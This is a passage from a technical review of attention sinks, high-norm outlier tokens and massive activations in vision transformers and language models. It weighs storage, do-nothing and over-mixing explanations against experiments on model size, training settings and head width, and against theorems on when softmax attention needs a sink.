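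Global information and large norms also don't always occur together. In the original DINO, which has no high-norm patches, Shi and colleagues found that the patch most similar to the class token lay outside the object's bounding box in more than half of the images. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates high-norm patches more with texture and low-level structure, which one would not expect if they stored global information.

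Ma and colleagues think that the global information leaks in from the class token. They tracked the affected patches through DINOv2-L layer by layer. Attention from these patches to the class token rose first, peaking at 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20. The researchers then capped the attention that patches could give to the class token and redistributed the excess among the other patches.

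Blocking that attention completely cut the affected patches' average norm from 523 to 124 in DINOv2-L, where ordinary background patches had norms of about 50. In DINOv2-g it fell from 478 to 53, so the outliers nearly disappeared. In OpenCLIP-L it fell only from 109 to 89. Attention to the class token therefore contributes heavily to large norms in DINOv2 but much less in OpenCLIP. This result doesn't distinguish leakage from storage, because patches that store information must get it from somewhere, and the class token is an obvious source. The masked networks were better at localizing and segmenting objects, but those tasks mainly test whether patches have kept their local content.

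A direct way to test whether outlier patches store information about the image is to replace their content with values that are the same for every image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports such a test in OpenCLIP-B. Switching off the neurons that create outliers lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the outliers mattered for classification. The researchers then replaced the outliers with a fixed key and a fixed value for each attention head, averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, so constants were enough for this task.

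This result fits an observation by Darcet and colleagues that, in OpenCLIP, the outliers show up clearly in maps of the keys and queries but not in maps of the values. Whatever makes the outliers unusual therefore doesn't seem to reach the positions that attend to them, and they seem to absorb attention more than they store information.

The evidence on DINOv2 is more mixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues used versions trained with registers, which take over the outliers' role, and replaced each register's value at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.2% in the large model and stayed at 87.0% in the giant one, so classification did not depend on any information about individual images that the registers may have stored.

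Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, reached a different conclusion about the same family of models. In the last layer, they let the class token draw on only the registers or only the patches. In the small and base models, the patches-only output was nearly the same as the full output. In the giant model, the registers-only output was closer to the full output than the patches-only output was, and a classifier that worked on the full output did badly on the patches-only output.

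A few huge coordinates can also make a register look constant when it varies with the image. In the giant model, the highest-norm register's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but those coordinates dominate the figure. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), for example, have a similarity of 0.9999 even though only their first coordinates match. Normalization shrinks the huge coordinates before the attention computation, and the network can then use the others.

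These findings are compatible if the registers carry information that the class token already has. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to the class token and the average patch gave a classifier no clear benefit, which suggests that the information overlaps. Another possible explanation is that the registers' value vectors are nearly constant across images and the class token varies only how much attention it gives to each register. The output from registers alone would then differ between images even though the registers stored no information about the images.

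Neither freezing experiment used the outlier patches of the original DINOv2-g, on which the recycling hypothesis is based. Both also measured accuracy on ImageNet, where Darcet and colleagues found one of the smallest gaps between outliers and normal patches. A better test would swap the contents of outliers between two images in DINOv2-g, keep the huge shared coordinates unchanged, and measure the effect on a task such as Aircraft, where the gap was 62 points. If the network's prediction moved towards the other image, that would suggest it uses the outliers as memory.

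## Model size and training duration in vision and language models

Darcet and colleagues based the phrase "large, sufficiently trained" on what they saw in DINOv2. They compared six sizes of the model, from Tiny to giant, and found high-norm patches only in the three largest. In the giant model, these patches appeared after about a third of training. Once the model was fully trained, they began to separate from the other patches around layer 15 of 40.

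One would expect this pattern if networks repurpose patches once they have spare parameters, but it hasn't held up well outside DINOv2. Some small vision transformers also have outliers, and language models form attention sinks at sizes where it is hard to believe that any parameters are idle.

### Small vision transformers

The original paper already contained counterexamples. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had outliers at both the Base and Large sizes, so Darcet and colleagues suspected that the training method matters as well as size and training length. In *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) also found high-norm patches in DeiT-III Small, which registers only partly removed.

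Baxevanakis and colleagues defined "large" as more than 300 million parameters and tested models above and below that size. DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B are well below it, and both had outliers. OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had none. The OpenCLIP comparison is rough because it relies on the base model's higher norms, and the norms of ordinary patches can also differ between models. Still, the results for DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B show that small models can have outliers.

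The hierarchical model PVT also seems to have a size threshold. Its patch norms fall into two groups at every size except the smallest. PVT-b2, which has the two groups, has 25.4 million parameters, while DINOv2-B has about 86 million and no outliers. So even where outliers depend on size within a family, one family's threshold does little to predict another's.

Counting high-norm patches can also miss some patches with anomalous features. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that in some models these patches have lower norms than the rest, and that the norms differ even between models with very similar training objectives.

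### The training objective

DINOv2 differs from DeiT-III and OpenCLIP in training loss as well as size, since only its loss covers the content of hidden patches. Overwriting a patch could therefore worsen a small DINOv2 model's score on the hidden-patch task, but it would do little harm to a small DeiT-III model. This could explain why DeiT-III and OpenCLIP have outliers at sizes where DINOv2 has none. A larger DINOv2 model might learn which patches it can overwrite without worsening its score.

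DINO doesn't fit this account. It has no hidden-patch loss, so overwriting a patch should do little harm, yet it has no outliers. The DINO models in these comparisons were only Small and Base, though, which might explain the absence. The families also differ in their data and in how they distort images during training. Separating these causes would require training several sizes with each objective on the same images. Darcet and colleagues' comparison of six sizes covers only one objective, but it remains the best evidence that size matters in vision.

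### What else changes with size

Even in DINOv2, the size threshold is only indirect evidence of spare parameters, because depth could explain it as well as parameter count could. The standard Base design has 12 layers and the Large design has 24. The outliers form around layer 15 in the giant model and layer 17 in the large one, and a 12-layer network ends before either. However, outliers don't always require more than 12 layers, since DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP-B have 12 layers and do have outliers.

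The spare-capacity explanation also requires the extra parameters to be idle, and none of these studies measured whether they were. Accuracy is the closest proxy. When Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the released DINOv2 models without registers on ImageNet, the small, base, large and giant versions scored 81.2%, 84.3%, 86.1% and 86.9%. The largest gain was from small to base, neither of which has outliers, and the gains shrank at the large and giant sizes, which do. This loosely fits the spare-capacity explanation, but a network can also use all its weights and still gain little from them because the remaining errors are harder to fix.

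Repurposing might also start at a certain size because small networks fail to detect redundant patches, or because larger ones have more attention heads to switch off and more layers whose mixing must be limited. A better test would keep the network the same and vary the difficulty of the task. A harder task should reduce repurposing if the spare-parameter account is right, but there is no obvious reason it would if the network requires a place for unneeded attention to go.

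### Very small language models

Small language models also repurpose positions, contrary to the claim that only large networks do. Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in every model family they tested, in models as small as Pythia-14M. Pythia is a set of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes with the same recipe, releasing more than 150 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) for each. A model with 14 million parameters is far too small to predict English well, so training should put all of them to use.

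The sink ratio clearly rose with model size only in the Pythia family. In Llama 2, it was 92.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 91.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model. These figures are hard to reconcile with an appendix to the same paper, which describes a rise with size within families generally. The OPT family had stronger sinks than Pythia at similar sizes but did not perform better.

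Massive activations depend more on model size. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the largest activation in nine Pythia models and divided it by the median in the same layer. The ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion. Most of the rise came below 1 billion parameters. The smallest model has no massive activations by the usual definition, but its layers show the same sharp spike in a few coordinates. A fixed cutoff would make this gradual growth look like a size threshold.

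The high norms also appear early in training. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in Pythia models of various sizes, the first token and the full stop already had much higher norms than other tokens after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps. The paper contrasts this with vision transformers, where Darcet and colleagues saw high norms only late in training and only in large models. Pythia's 5,000 steps are about 3.5% of its training, which is very early for a network to have finished learning its main task and have parameters left over.

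The causal mask probably accounts for some of the difference. A language model can use the first position in every sequence, because every later token can attend to it, whereas a vision transformer has to identify an uninformative patch in each new image.

Sinks elsewhere in a text are a closer match for outlier patches, and they seem to depend on model size. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens far into a text that behave normally in the early layers and become sinks in the middle of the network. These tokens mostly carry little meaning and can occur anywhere. Secondary sinks are absent or very weak in small base models, though some larger models lack them too. This is what we would expect if finding an uninformative position takes skill, because small models would then use the position that is always in the same place, and only larger ones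 would find others.

### Data and training steps

Gu and colleagues also trained small models in which they could change one setting at a time. Their default was a Llama-style network with ten layers and about 60 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. It trained for 20,000 steps of a million tokens each, drawn from a set of 5 billion. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and grew from then on, and the finished model had a sink ratio of 18.2%.

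Next, they cut the amount of training text but kept the number of steps the same. With 50 million or 100 million unique training tokens, the sink ratio stayed below 1%. The 50-million-token model saw each token about 400 times and had more parameters than unique tokens. If spare parameters caused sinks, this model should have been likely to develop them.

The result is hard to interpret because the models with little data also began to overfit, memorizing their training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Gu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters, not the overfitting. But the overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks would normally have appeared, so the timing doesn't show which of the two was responsible. The experiment does show that excess parameters alone aren't enough to produce a sink.

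Sinks also depend on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. When Gu and colleagues halved the rate and doubled the number of steps to compensate, the sink ratio fell slightly, from 18.2% to 16.8%. With a quarter of the original rate and four times as many steps, it fell to 6.3%, about a third of the default. That model trained for 80,000 steps and predicted text better than the default, with a validation loss of 3.67 against 3.73.

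Changing the batch size (the amount of text per step) made almost no difference. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had a large effect. Its default strength was 0.1. Without weight decay the sink ratio was 15.2%, and at a strength of 0.5 it was 41.1%, even though the model's loss got worse, from 3.73 to 3.80. At a strength of 5 the model barely learned anything and had no sinks. So a model has to learn reasonably well before sinks form, but after that the number of sinks depends heavily on how the optimizer reaches its solution.

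Training a finished model further as a chatbot barely changed the ratio for Llama 3 8B, which went from 99.0% to 98.9%, but the ratio for Mistral-7B dropped from 97.5% to 88.3%.

### Longer training at 7 billion parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran similar experiments at a more realistic size, training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens. They recorded the largest activation and the sink ratio.

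| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 billion tokens | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3 | 1,848 |
| Learning rate cut to a quarter | 11.8 | 18.6 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate halved | 10.7 | 31.8 | 2,251 |
| Learning rate doubled | 10.0 | 51.5 | 3,773 |
| Learning rate quadrupled | 10.2 | 39.2 | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8 | 2,870 |
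| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Slower-adapting optimizer (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9 | 1,855 |

Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio by 17 points but cut the largest activation by more than half. Removing weight decay lowered the sink ratio and raised the largest activation. These runs suggest that once the activation is large enough, making it larger adds nothing to the sink. If a token attracted attention simply by having a large norm, the sink ratio and the activation should rise and fall together. The runs also mean that longer training can increase repurposing for one function but not for another in the same model.

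Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the sink ratio as a good proxy for how healthy the optimization is. Their table supports this only in part. Three runs ended with a perplexity of 10.7 but had sink ratios of 20.9%, 31.8% and 56.8%. The run at 56.8% had a higher sink ratio than the baseline, although the baseline was the better model.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) offers weight decay as a possible reason for the fall in the largest activation. Its main experiments use a 51-million-parameter model. When training continued from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the typical size of the activations kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined on its usual schedule. The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate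 it levelled off instead of falling.

They explain the rise and peak as a balance between two forces. Let w be the weights that write a large coordinate into the residual stream, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The loss makes these weights grow at the relative rate

$$G=\frac{-\langle w,g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

while weight decay shrinks them at the rate λ. They grow while G is above λ and shrink once it falls below. If the numerator stayed at a constant value c, growth would stop at

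$$\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

so four times as much weight decay would halve the peak. The measured peaks do scale roughly as λ to the power −1/2, and with λ set to zero the activation had not peaked by the end of the run. The gradient alone was far too weak to keep the weights large, at about 0.0001 against a decay strength of 0.01 in Pythia. However, the optimizer, AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which amplifies a push that is small but persistent.

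This fits the huge activations that Sun, Canziani and colleagues got without weight decay. It may also explain the smaller ones after 200 billion tokens, though nobody has tested that in the 7-billion-parameter model. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor measure of spare capacity, since changing a single optimizer setting can change that size severalfold. McClendon and colleagues cite stronger evidence of this, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer other than Adam. It had none of the usual activation outliers, even though it was large and thoroughly trained by the standards of DINOv2.

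Training duration also complicates the size comparisons. In Pythia-410M, the ratio of the largest activation to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000, but the gap between the few largest coordinates and the next largest kept widening until the end of training, when it reached a factor of about 17. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also found that the ratio to the median peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined in the first and last few layers, while in the middle layers it was still rising when training stopped. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ because one is further along in training, and McClendon and colleagues warn that comparisons between their own models and Pythia mix the effects of size and training duration.

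### From 8 billion to 405 billion parameters

Barbero and colleagues made the widest comparison of sizes in language, measuring sinks in three Llama 3.1 models. They counted a head only if the first token received at least 0.8 of its attention on average, a much stricter test than the usual 0.3.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0 |
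| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3 |

The strict threshold probably explains why this comparison shows growth where Gu and colleagues saw little in the Llama models. At a threshold of 0.3, Llama 3 8B already has a sink in 99% of its heads, so a larger model could hardly score higher.

The number of heads without a strong sink also grows with model size, from about 550 to 1,360 to 3,500, so the larger models have more active heads as well as more inactive ones. More than three quarters of the heads in the largest model are inactive most of the time, which could be a sign of spare capacity, but these heads may still do something important on the few tokens for which they are needed.

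Barbero and colleagues interpret the growth as necessary, in line with their argument that deeper networks have to do more to limit mixing. Their figures don't show which of the two readings is correct, because depth, width and the number of heads all increase together from one model to the next.

A better way to separate model size from the need for sinks is to vary the need and keep the size fixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, using sequences of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with sequences of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although all the models reached a similar loss. Parameter count can't explain the difference because it was the same in every model. The effect seems to be weaker in larger models. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens at 7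 billion parameters, the sink ratio rose only from 42.1% to 46.0%.

### Width per head

In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, the width of each attention head (the number of dimensions in its queries and keys) affected sinks more than any other architectural setting tested. Raising it from 8 to 128 increased the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%, with a rise at every step. The largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818.

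Wider heads also mean more parameters, so this result alone could reflect spare capacity. Changing the width while keeping the parameter count fixed can test this. The size of a layer's attention matrices depends on the number of heads multiplied by their width, so 512 heads of width 8 have as many parameters as 32 heads of width 128. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with both combinations and several others.

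| Heads per layer | Width per head | Heads × width | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 10.4 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 32 | 4,096 | 10.3 | 41.1 |
| 32 | 128 | 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 10.1 | 52.1 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 10.4 | 37.1 |

With the number of parameters fixed, the sink ratio still ranged from 11.0% to 52.1%. The last row is stronger evidence, because eight wide heads have a quarter of the attention parameters of 512 narrow ones but more than three times the sink ratio. The effect of head width therefore doesn't come from surplus parameters.

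This fits Sun, Canziani and colleagues' argument that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others. Suppose there are 1,000 other tokens, all with scores near zero. For the sink to get 30% of the attention, its score has to be about 6, because

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.3\times 1000}{0.7}\right)\approx 6.1$$

The head must produce that gap when it has nothing to add, remove it when it does, and still tell ordinary tokens apart. In trained models the sink's keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. Reserving one dimension uses an eighth of the dimensions that a head of width 8 has for comparing tokens, but less than a hundredth of those in a head of width 128.

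However, width per head can't explain the size effects described above. All three Llama 3.1 models have heads of width 128, and standard vision transformers have heads of width 64 at both Base and Large. Something else, such as depth, must cause the growth in Llama and the threshold in DINOv2.

The effect may also level off or depend on the model. Gu and colleagues split the same 768 dimensions of their 60-million-parameter model into eight, four, two or one heads, which made the heads 96, 192, 384 or 768 dimensions wide. The sink ratios were 18.2%, 10.7%, 13.0% and 19.5%, respectively, so they did not rise steadily with head width. However, even the narrowest heads were fairly wide, and the single-head model had only ten heads in total, so its ratio is a coarse measure.

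Only the last increase in head width fits the idea that wide heads have spare dimensions even when the network has no spare parameters. From 128 to 256 dimensions, the sink ratio rose by six points while perplexity stayed at 10.1. But as the heads widened from 8 to 128, with the number of parameters fixed, perplexity improved from 10.7 to 10.1, so the network was using the added width for prediction while it formed more sinks.

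## Why softmax attention needs somewhere to put its weight

Some attention heads are needed only occasionally. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed in front of the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker has the smallest, so the head's output is large in the first case and very small in the second. Ran-Milo cites a similar head in Llama 2-7B, which attends to many different tokens in computer code but to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

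### A head with nothing to add

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) set out the do-nothing argument in *Quantizable Transformers*, while trying to make transformers easier to compress into 8-bit numbers. In two late layers of BERT, more than 97% of the extreme values they recorded were at separators, full stops and commas. The head they examined gave almost all its attention to these tokens, which had small value vectors. A vision transformer with 22 million parameters showed a similar pattern with background patches, although their value vectors were not as close to zero.

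Their explanation has four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts its weight on tokens with little information. It can learn to give these tokens small value vectors because no other position needs their content.
2. Softmax gives the remaining tokens very small weights only if the scores are far apart.
3. Normalization shrinks large values before the attention step, so the previous feed-forward block has to write an enormous value to produce that gap.
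4. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so the gradient keeps widening the gap as training continues.

The first two steps, about parking attention weight, follow from softmax itself. The last two, about the large norm, are less certain. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, for example, doubling the training text halved the largest activation, whereas the fourth step implies that it should have grown.

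Against 1,000 ordinary keys with equal scores, a gap of about 6 gives the sink 30% of the attention, but switching a head off takes a larger one. If the sink's score is higher by s, its weight is

$$a_{\text{sink}}=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1000}$$

If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores, the sink takes 99% of the weight when its score exceeds theirs by ln(99 × 1000) ≈ 11.5. Taking 99.9% requires a gap of 13.8, and no finite gap gives 100%. A text ten times as long adds 2.3 to the required gap. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vector is unusually short, so the gap comes from the angle between the key and the queries, not from the key's length.

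If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is $1-a_{\text{sink}}$ times what it would be if the head attended only to the other tokens. With 99% of the attention on the sink, the output is a hundredth of that size. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this an implicit gate.

Without a sink, a head could spread its weight evenly, which gives a small output if the value vectors mostly cancel out. The average of 1,000 value vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions has a length of only about 0.03. But token vectors in trained language models tend to point in similar directions, as Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues found in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026). If the value vectors share a component of length 0.5, averaging more of them won't bring the length below about 0.5. With 99%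 of the weight on a sink, that shared component would add only 0.005 to the output.

Fesser and colleagues tested which solution training finds. They trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and to copy all the others, so switching the head off permanently would not work. In the runs they tested, one token's value vector shrank towards zero and the tokens with the feature attended to it, rather than mixing value vectors that cancel out. This shows that training readily finds a sink, but it doesn't prove that a sink is the only solution.

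### The trigger task

Ran-Milo proves that a sink is sometimes necessary. Each sequence in his task begins with a token that has no content. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Every token after the first has random numbers as its content, and separate coordinates mark each token as first, trigger or ordinary.

At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. For example, if the first token is followed by two ordinary tokens with contents 0.2 and 0.6 and then a trigger with content 0.4, the correct content output at the trigger is 0.4, and the output at the other three positions must be zero. The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

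Ran-Milo measures a model by its largest error at any position in any possible sequence. His first theorem covers a single layer with one softmax head. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$a_{i1}\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every non-trigger position i. The first token must therefore take nearly all the attention wherever the model has to stay silent. The result holds however the model was trained, so it is a claim of strict necessity for this design and task.

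### Why a head without a sink fails

The proof shows that without a sink, the head would have to erase content it needs at the trigger. Let $V$ be the head's combined value and output matrices, so token $x_k$ contributes $a_{ik}Vx_k$ to the output at position $i$. The first position can attend only to itself and must output zero, so $V$ maps the first token to a vector no longer than $η$.

Suppose some non-trigger position gives an ordinary token x a weight of at least γ. One might expect x's contribution to cancel against those of other tokens, but short sequences rule this out. When x is in position 2, the head can see only x and the first token, and it still has to output zero. The contribution of x there can be at most 2η. Adding more tokens can only lower x's softmax weight, so its contribution stays small in longer sequences too. With a similar step for pairs of tokens, Ran-Milo obtains

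$$\lVert Vx\rVert\le\frac{4\eta}{\gamma}$$

If γ is fixed and the error is tiny, V must almost completely erase x, but the head also has to use V to output x's content at the trigger.

To get the contradiction, Ran-Milo takes two erased tokens that differ in only one number and puts each in front of the same trigger. The correct outputs differ because the averages differ. The model's outputs come almost entirely from the trigger, whose contribution can vary in size but always points in the same direction. Ran-Milo then removes that direction and compares what remains.

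For example, let γ = 0.2 and η = 0.001, so that $Vx$ has a length of at most 0.02. If the two tokens differ by 1 in a suitably chosen coordinate, the correct outputs still differ by at least 0.35 after removing the trigger's direction, but the model's outputs can differ by at most 0.042. The model must therefore be wrong by at least 0.15 on one of the sequences, which contradicts the assumed error of 0.001.

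With a sink, V can preserve the content of every ordinary token, and the head can still contribute almost nothing to the output by giving those tokens almost no weight.

### Several layers, and attention without a fixed total

Ran-Milo's theorem for several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that, for nearly all inputs with the trigger at position 3 or later, at least one non-trigger position in at least one layer gives almost all its attention to the first token.

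The proof uses only position 2, which can attend only to the first token and itself. If position 2 puts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attention on itself in each of D layers, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the final weight stays on its own content, and the same contradiction follows. The theorem is therefore compatible with a network in which only position 2 attends to the first token. The usual measure of a sink averages over all positions, so this pattern would not count as one.

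The argument also requires more accuracy as depth increases. With four layers and a threshold of 90% of the attention, it works only if the model's largest error is below about 0.00001.

Ran-Milo then shows that the task itself does not require a sink. He replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions so far, not counting the first:

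$$a_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,s_{ij})}{i-1}$$

He chooses queries and keys so that the trigger has a score of 1 with itself and with every ordinary token before it, and all other scores are zero. At the trigger, the weights produce exactly the right average. At every other position the weights are all zero, so the head outputs zero. The error is zero, and the first token never receives attention from later positions.

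The difference comes from the minimum total weight, not from the exponential function in softmax. Ran-Milo notes that the necessity proof works for any attention rule whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises another token's weight. Softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator has no such minimum, so the proof does not apply to it.

### Experiments on the task

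Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, every non-trigger position put nearly all its attention on the first token, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on the first token.

He also trained deeper models with residual connections and several heads per layer, which the theorems don't cover. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads formed sinks. In one with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no attention. None of the heads in the equivalent ReLU models formed a sink.

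Training stopped once the largest error in a batch was below 0.01, a much larger error than the proofs allow. The softmax models therefore formed sinks at an error level where the theorems don't yet require them. This is good evidence that training favours sinks on this task, but it doesn't directly test whether sinks are strictly necessary.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems cover models made only of attention, with one head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward blocks or normalization. A feed-forward block could get around the single-layer result. Suppose a head writes the average of the preceding tokens at every position, using coordinates of the residual stream that are otherwise empty. If m is one number in that average, always between −1 and 1, and t is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, the feed-forward block can add

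$$-\max(0,\,m-2t)+\max(0,\,-m-2t)$$

This equals −m at ordinary positions, which cancels the head's output, and 0 at the trigger, which leaves the average in place. The whole block then solves the task without a sink. So Ran-Milo's result shows that a head needs a sink if its own output must be zero, but not that a complete transformer needs one whenever the final result must be zero. The workaround uses extra coordinates and neurons, so a sink may still require fewer of both.

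Súkeník and colleagues point to another strong assumption, that any pair of tokens that can occur together late in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. This lets the proof move tokens into short sequences, but a model that adds position information to its vectors may represent the same word differently at position 500 and position 2.

Their own theorem avoids this assumption. In their setting, a head must output zero at some tokens and copy an earlier token's content at others, and the first token's value vector is zero. They also assume that the vectors in each sequence are either linearly independent or all on one side of a plane through the origin, and that the outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs. Under these conditions, a head can output exactly zero only by attending entirely to the first token.

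In the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the other tokens' vectors all pointed away from the first token's, so they met the condition of lying on one side. This makes it more plausible that the do-nothing argument applies to real language models. But the theorem only concerns the output of a single head, so the feed-forward workaround remains possible.

Both theorems also assume a distinctive first token that can serve as the sink, but real models don't need a special marker for this. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without fixing the marker in first place, the first token still became a sink in 65% of heads, compared with 91% when the marker always came first.

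Ran-Milo's result does not require the sink to have a large norm. In his task, the first token is the sink, and its vector has a length of exactly 1. Every other token's vector has an indicator of 1 plus random content, so none is shorter. The sink's vector is also identical in every sequence, so it cannot store anything about the rest of the input. The theorem therefore supports the necessity explanation for attention sinks, but not for large norms or the storage of global state.

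### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their effect on the whole network instead of a single head. They argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the tokens' vectors too similar. They distinguish two forms. In rank collapse, all the vectors approach their average as depth increases. In representational collapse, the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical as the text before them grows longer.

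A simplified network shows how a sink could help. Suppose each layer adds a fraction a of the average vector to every token. The differences between tokens stay the same, but their shared part grows by a factor of 1 + a per layer, so the differences become relatively smaller. With a = 1, the shared part grows by a factor of about 4 billion over 32 layers. If a sink with a zero value vector takes 90% of the attention, a falls to 0.1 and the shared part grows by a factor of only about 21.

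To test the idea in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, and the attention maps became smoother. So the sink limits mixing in this model. But Gemma had learned to rely on that token, and a network that never had a sink might have learned another way to keep its tokens distinct.

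Súkeník and colleagues show that a head's value and output matrices can, in principle, push tokens apart even when the head attends to all of them equally. This rarely happened in the trained models they studied. About half the heads met their condition for tokens to become more alike as attention spreads out, and few met the condition for the opposite. When they replaced Llama 3 8B's attention with uniform attention, the tokens became considerably more similar. However, Llama's value and output matrices had also developed alongside sinks, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one on Gemma.

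*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in several models, mixing drops after the first few layers from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4, on a scale where high values mean nearly uniform attention. This fits the over-mixing account, but any head that attends to a single token gets a low score, whether or not that token is a sink.

A token can also avoid mixing by attending to itself, so limiting mixing doesn't strictly require a sink. The head still updates the token, but no information passes between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues found that at least 40% of the attention went from tokens to themselves in 6% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

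They argue that sinks are more common than self-attention, where each token attends to itself, because sinks need smaller weights. If all the tokens in a sequence of length $T$ are unrelated, the weight decay penalty on the query and key matrices is proportional to $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and to $T+1$ for self-attention. At 1,000 tokens, the penalty for self-attention is about 32 times as large. A sink needs only one direction that every query shares, whereas self-attention has to match each token with its own key. This difference could help explain why stronger weight decay increased the sink ratio in Gu and colleagues' small models.

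The do-nothing and over-mixing accounts differ most clearly for short inputs and shallow networks. Over-mixing should hardly matter in a one-layer model with 16 tokens, but Ran-Milo's models still formed strong sinks in that setting. Barbero and colleagues' language models, however, had almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, though their heads presumably still had nothing to add at many positions. The need to do nothing may therefore be enough to produce a sink when a task requires an output of exactly zero, while in ordinary language models a small amount of unwanted output may not matter much until the text gets long.

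### Concentration as a side effect of training

A third account does not require the sink to be useful. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a model that outputs V softmax(a), where V is a matrix of value vectors and a is a list of attention scores. Many combinations of values and weights give the same output, including ones with equal weights. They asked which combination gradient descent would reach.

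Let $u_i$ measure how far value vector i points in the direction that lowers the loss, and let $w_i$ be its softmax weight. Up to a shared positive factor, training changes them at the rates

$$\dot u_i\propto w_i,\qquad \dot a_i\propto w_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j w_ju_j\Big)$$

A token's score rises if its value vector is more useful than the weighted average and falls if it is less useful. If two tokens start with equal weights and usefulness of 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.15, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. The first token then has more weight, so its value vector improves faster and the gap between the two tokens widens further.

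Varre and colleagues prove that one token eventually receives all the attention weight under the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. Under a squared-error loss, the weight concentrates only partially because the gradient fades too quickly. They saw no comparable effect with sigmoid or ReLU attention, which do not compare each token with an average.

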